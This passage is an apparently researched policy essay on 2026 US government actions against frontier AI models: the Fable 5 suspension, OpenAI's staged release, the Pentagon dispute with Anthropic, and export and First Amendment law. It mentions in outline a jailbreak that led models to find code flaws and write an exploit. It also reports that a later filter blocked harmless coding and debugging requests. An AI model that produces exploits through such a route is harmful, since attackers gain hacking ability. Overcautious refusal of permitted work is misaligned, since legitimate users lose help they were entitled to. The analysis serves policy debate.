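Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

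Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did not deprive attackers of these abilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the security experts who signed the open letter supported its position, and Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. The government may have had classified evidence of something worse, but there is no public sign of it.

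The June order is fairly weak evidence that monitoring leads to control. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they had approved it. A warning from Amazon led to the order. Export law gave Lutnick the power to act on that warning, so he could have sent the same letter even if the government had never tested a model. Better monitoring might even have prevented the shutdown, since testers could have tried Amazon's tasks on a few older models before he signed.

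There is better evidence that the power to block models makes monitoring harder to refuse. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

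### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

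OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI said the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the company's own "critical" level for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but never produced one that worked.

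OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" on social media. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do any of this. But two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, and that probably affected OpenAI's answer.

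### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over their contract. The company had accepted many military uses of Claude, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

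Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

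Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

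Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on March 3.

Because the Pentagon relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that officials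 had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which would be odd if they suspected it of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in a case about a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under this ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

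Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has overturned similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

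The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. An army that builds its plans around a model needs to know that the model will work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may do so. But it doesn't justify making a company that sells office software to the Pentagon stop using Claude for its own accounts.

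### Monitor, customer and regulator at once

A company whose regulator, customer and tester are separate can quarrel with one of them without losing the goodwill of the others. Anthropic could not do this in 2026, because the agencies in these roles all answered to the same president. The Commerce Department both tested its models and decided whether foreigners could use them. The Pentagon was a customer that could also affect Anthropic's sales to other companies, because so many of them want defence contracts.

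Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and officials ask the company to delay it by 12 days. If the company treats those sales as lost, agreeing costs $240 million. If it refuses, it expects a 20% chance of an order that takes the model offline for 18 days. The expected cost of refusing is 0.2 × 18 × $20 million, or $72 million, so the company should refuse. But suppose it also sees a 20% chance that refusing would lose it $1 billion of business with the government and its contractors. The expected cost of refusing then rises by $200 million to $272 million, and the company should agree, even if officials never mention the contracts.

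Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Some observers suspected that the June order continued the Pentagon dispute, but there is no direct evidence of this. Amazon's report gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act, and two weeks later the White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. But outsiders can't rule out a connection, because the department hasn't published a standard that would show whether it would have treated another company's model the same way.

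### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has, in effect, built a licensing system. It says officials now set the standards for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public can have them, though Congress has passed no law that clearly allows this. No single step created the system, but OpenAI saw what had happened to Anthropic, and each new "voluntary" request carries an implied threat.

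The think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but critics elsewhere share its view. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, told Fortune that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime.

Supporters of the administration can reply that a state must be able to act quickly against a real danger. If the jailbreak had given every Fable 5 user the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, a week of consultation could have been disastrous. Congress might take years to write a law, and the controls lasted only 18 days. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

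The need for speed is a good argument for an emergency power, but Lutnick could still have sent the letter on Friday and published his reasons a week later. The order lasted 18 days, but that doesn't show much restraint, because it applied "until further notice" and ended when Anthropic and the government reached a deal. A company with less money or fewer friends in the security industry might have waited much longer.

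The term "licensing" fits some of these events better than others. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners, and in practice it could serve nobody without one. OpenAI needed no licence but waited for approval as if it did. How officials have treated models released since then is less clear, because the framework for reviewing them is still unpublished. A company that can refuse a request, and knows that refusing is safe, is not subject to a licensing system, but Kessler's answer to Congress suggests that refusing is not safe.

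### What export law allows

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

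The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds several weaknesses in the order. Fable 5's customers use the model remotely and never receive its weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat this kind of remote use of software as an export. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

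The order's reach was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that is-informed letters are fairly common, but that the department has typically used them to stop a chip company from supplying particular Chinese buyers. This one covered all foreign nationals worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports some concern about foreign intelligence services, but it is much harder to connect that concern to ordinary foreign nationals.

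The 2018 act requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. The four members of Congress asked whether it had followed those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The department may answer that its power to impose interim controls lets it act first.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, and a ruling might have settled some of this. But Lutnick withdrew the order within weeks, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide. Anthropic could get its models back without winning a lawsuit, so it had little reason to risk a long fight with the department. An order that lasts a few weeks and ends in a deal can therefore escape judicial review, even if its legal basis is doubtful.

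### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish its human-readable source code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so it can be protected speech. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked proper safeguards, such as firm deadlines and court review.

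The next year, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to argue that the government can't require a licence to publish model weights.

The precedent is weaker than it sounds. The appeals court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore never became binding. In *Junger*, the judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

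Weights are also less like speech than source code is. A cryptographer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his program, but nobody can learn much by reading hundreds of billions of numbers in order. Weights look more like compiled code, the form of a program that computers run and people rarely read, and the *Bernstein* majority declined to decide whether its reasoning covered compiled code. A developer could answer that researchers study weights and publish their findings. That argument might work for an open-weight model, but Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 as a service and never published its weights, so its best argument would have to be about the text customers receive.

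For AI companies, the more useful part of *Bernstein* is probably its criticism of the procedure. Lutnick's order had no deadline, no published criteria and no appeal, much like the rules the panel rejected. But that criticism helps them only if a judge first accepts that the order restricted speech.

Judge Lin's First Amendment ruling avoided this problem because it protects what Amodei said about the Pentagon, whether or not Claude's output counts as speech. The ruling could protect any AI company that the government punishes for criticising it, but the company would have to prove that motive. Trump and Hegseth made that easier by announcing their reasons in public, while a careful official who wanted to punish a critic would cite a jailbreak as the reason.

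### What informal control costs

Delay is the most visible harm, and it affected defenders too. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks. If defenders have about seven months before open-weight models catch up, two weeks is around 7% of that time. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some of those requests presumably came from people fixing the kind of flaw the government was worried about.

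Foreign customers have learned that an American official can switch off their software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every internal tool that could send a request to a restricted model, and every foreign employee who could use one. A German hospital might decide that running a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers is less trouble, even if the model is less capable. American officials would then have less control than before.

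Informal approval also makes favouritism easy. The roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 first had a head start of almost two weeks over their competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or who secretly demands changes to a model's answers about politics. It offers these as examples of what the system would allow, and has no evidence that either has happened.

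Companies may also become less willing to look for problems. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release, and lost the model for 18 days over a weakness that it considered minor. Another company might respond by discouraging outsiders from looking for jailbreaks, or by keeping quiet about the ones it finds. Anthropic instead started a programme that invites researchers to report them, but smaller developers can't count on the lawyers, allies and attention in Washington that Anthropic has.

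Leaving every decision to companies would concentrate power too. Before June, Anthropic alone decided who could use the most capable hacking model in the world. The public can't remove a chief executive who makes that decision badly any more easily than it can remove a commerce secretary. The case for giving the government some power to block a model is therefore fairly strong. Even Anthropic supports such a power, as long as the process is set out in law and rests on technical facts.

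### Who should be able to block a model

Congress would have to decide who can block a model, on what evidence, for how long, and how a court would review the decision. In June, Lutnick could act alone, on evidence he didn't have to publish, for as long as he liked, and with no set route of appeal.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of this power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The Center describes two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act doesn't go as far because it includes no power to block a model.

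Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

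Court approval need not be slow. A federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, the government could have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12 but would have had to defend the decision by June 26. The judge would need technical advice and a way to see classified evidence, and might still defer to officials. The D.C. Circuit deferred in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during a war.

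The evidence standard in Anthropic's bill is a bigger problem. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of enabling a $100 billion attack on power companies in its first month, and that a month's delay would give the companies time to prevent it. The delay would cost $2 billion and avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is worthwhile. But because the attack probably won't happen, a judge who must find that a catastrophe is imminent might refuse to allow the delay. A better law would let officials block a model for a few weeks on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for a longer block.

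The evidence should also show what the model adds to the danger. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. These companies would be setting the standard for their own products, so the government's testers should check the scores and be free to change the scale. The four members of Congress also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order. A law could require the government to give developers that chance whenever the danger allows enough time for a fix.

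Some control over release doesn't need a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold in an existing category of its export rules. Every developer would then know which abilities worry officials, but a published threshold would be easier to evade.

A new law would achieve little if officials could ignore it and send another export control letter, so the Center for American Progress wants the safeguards it proposes to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act without such safeguards, the Act would remove one of the best legal objections to the June order and leave the next commerce secretary free to repeat the order.
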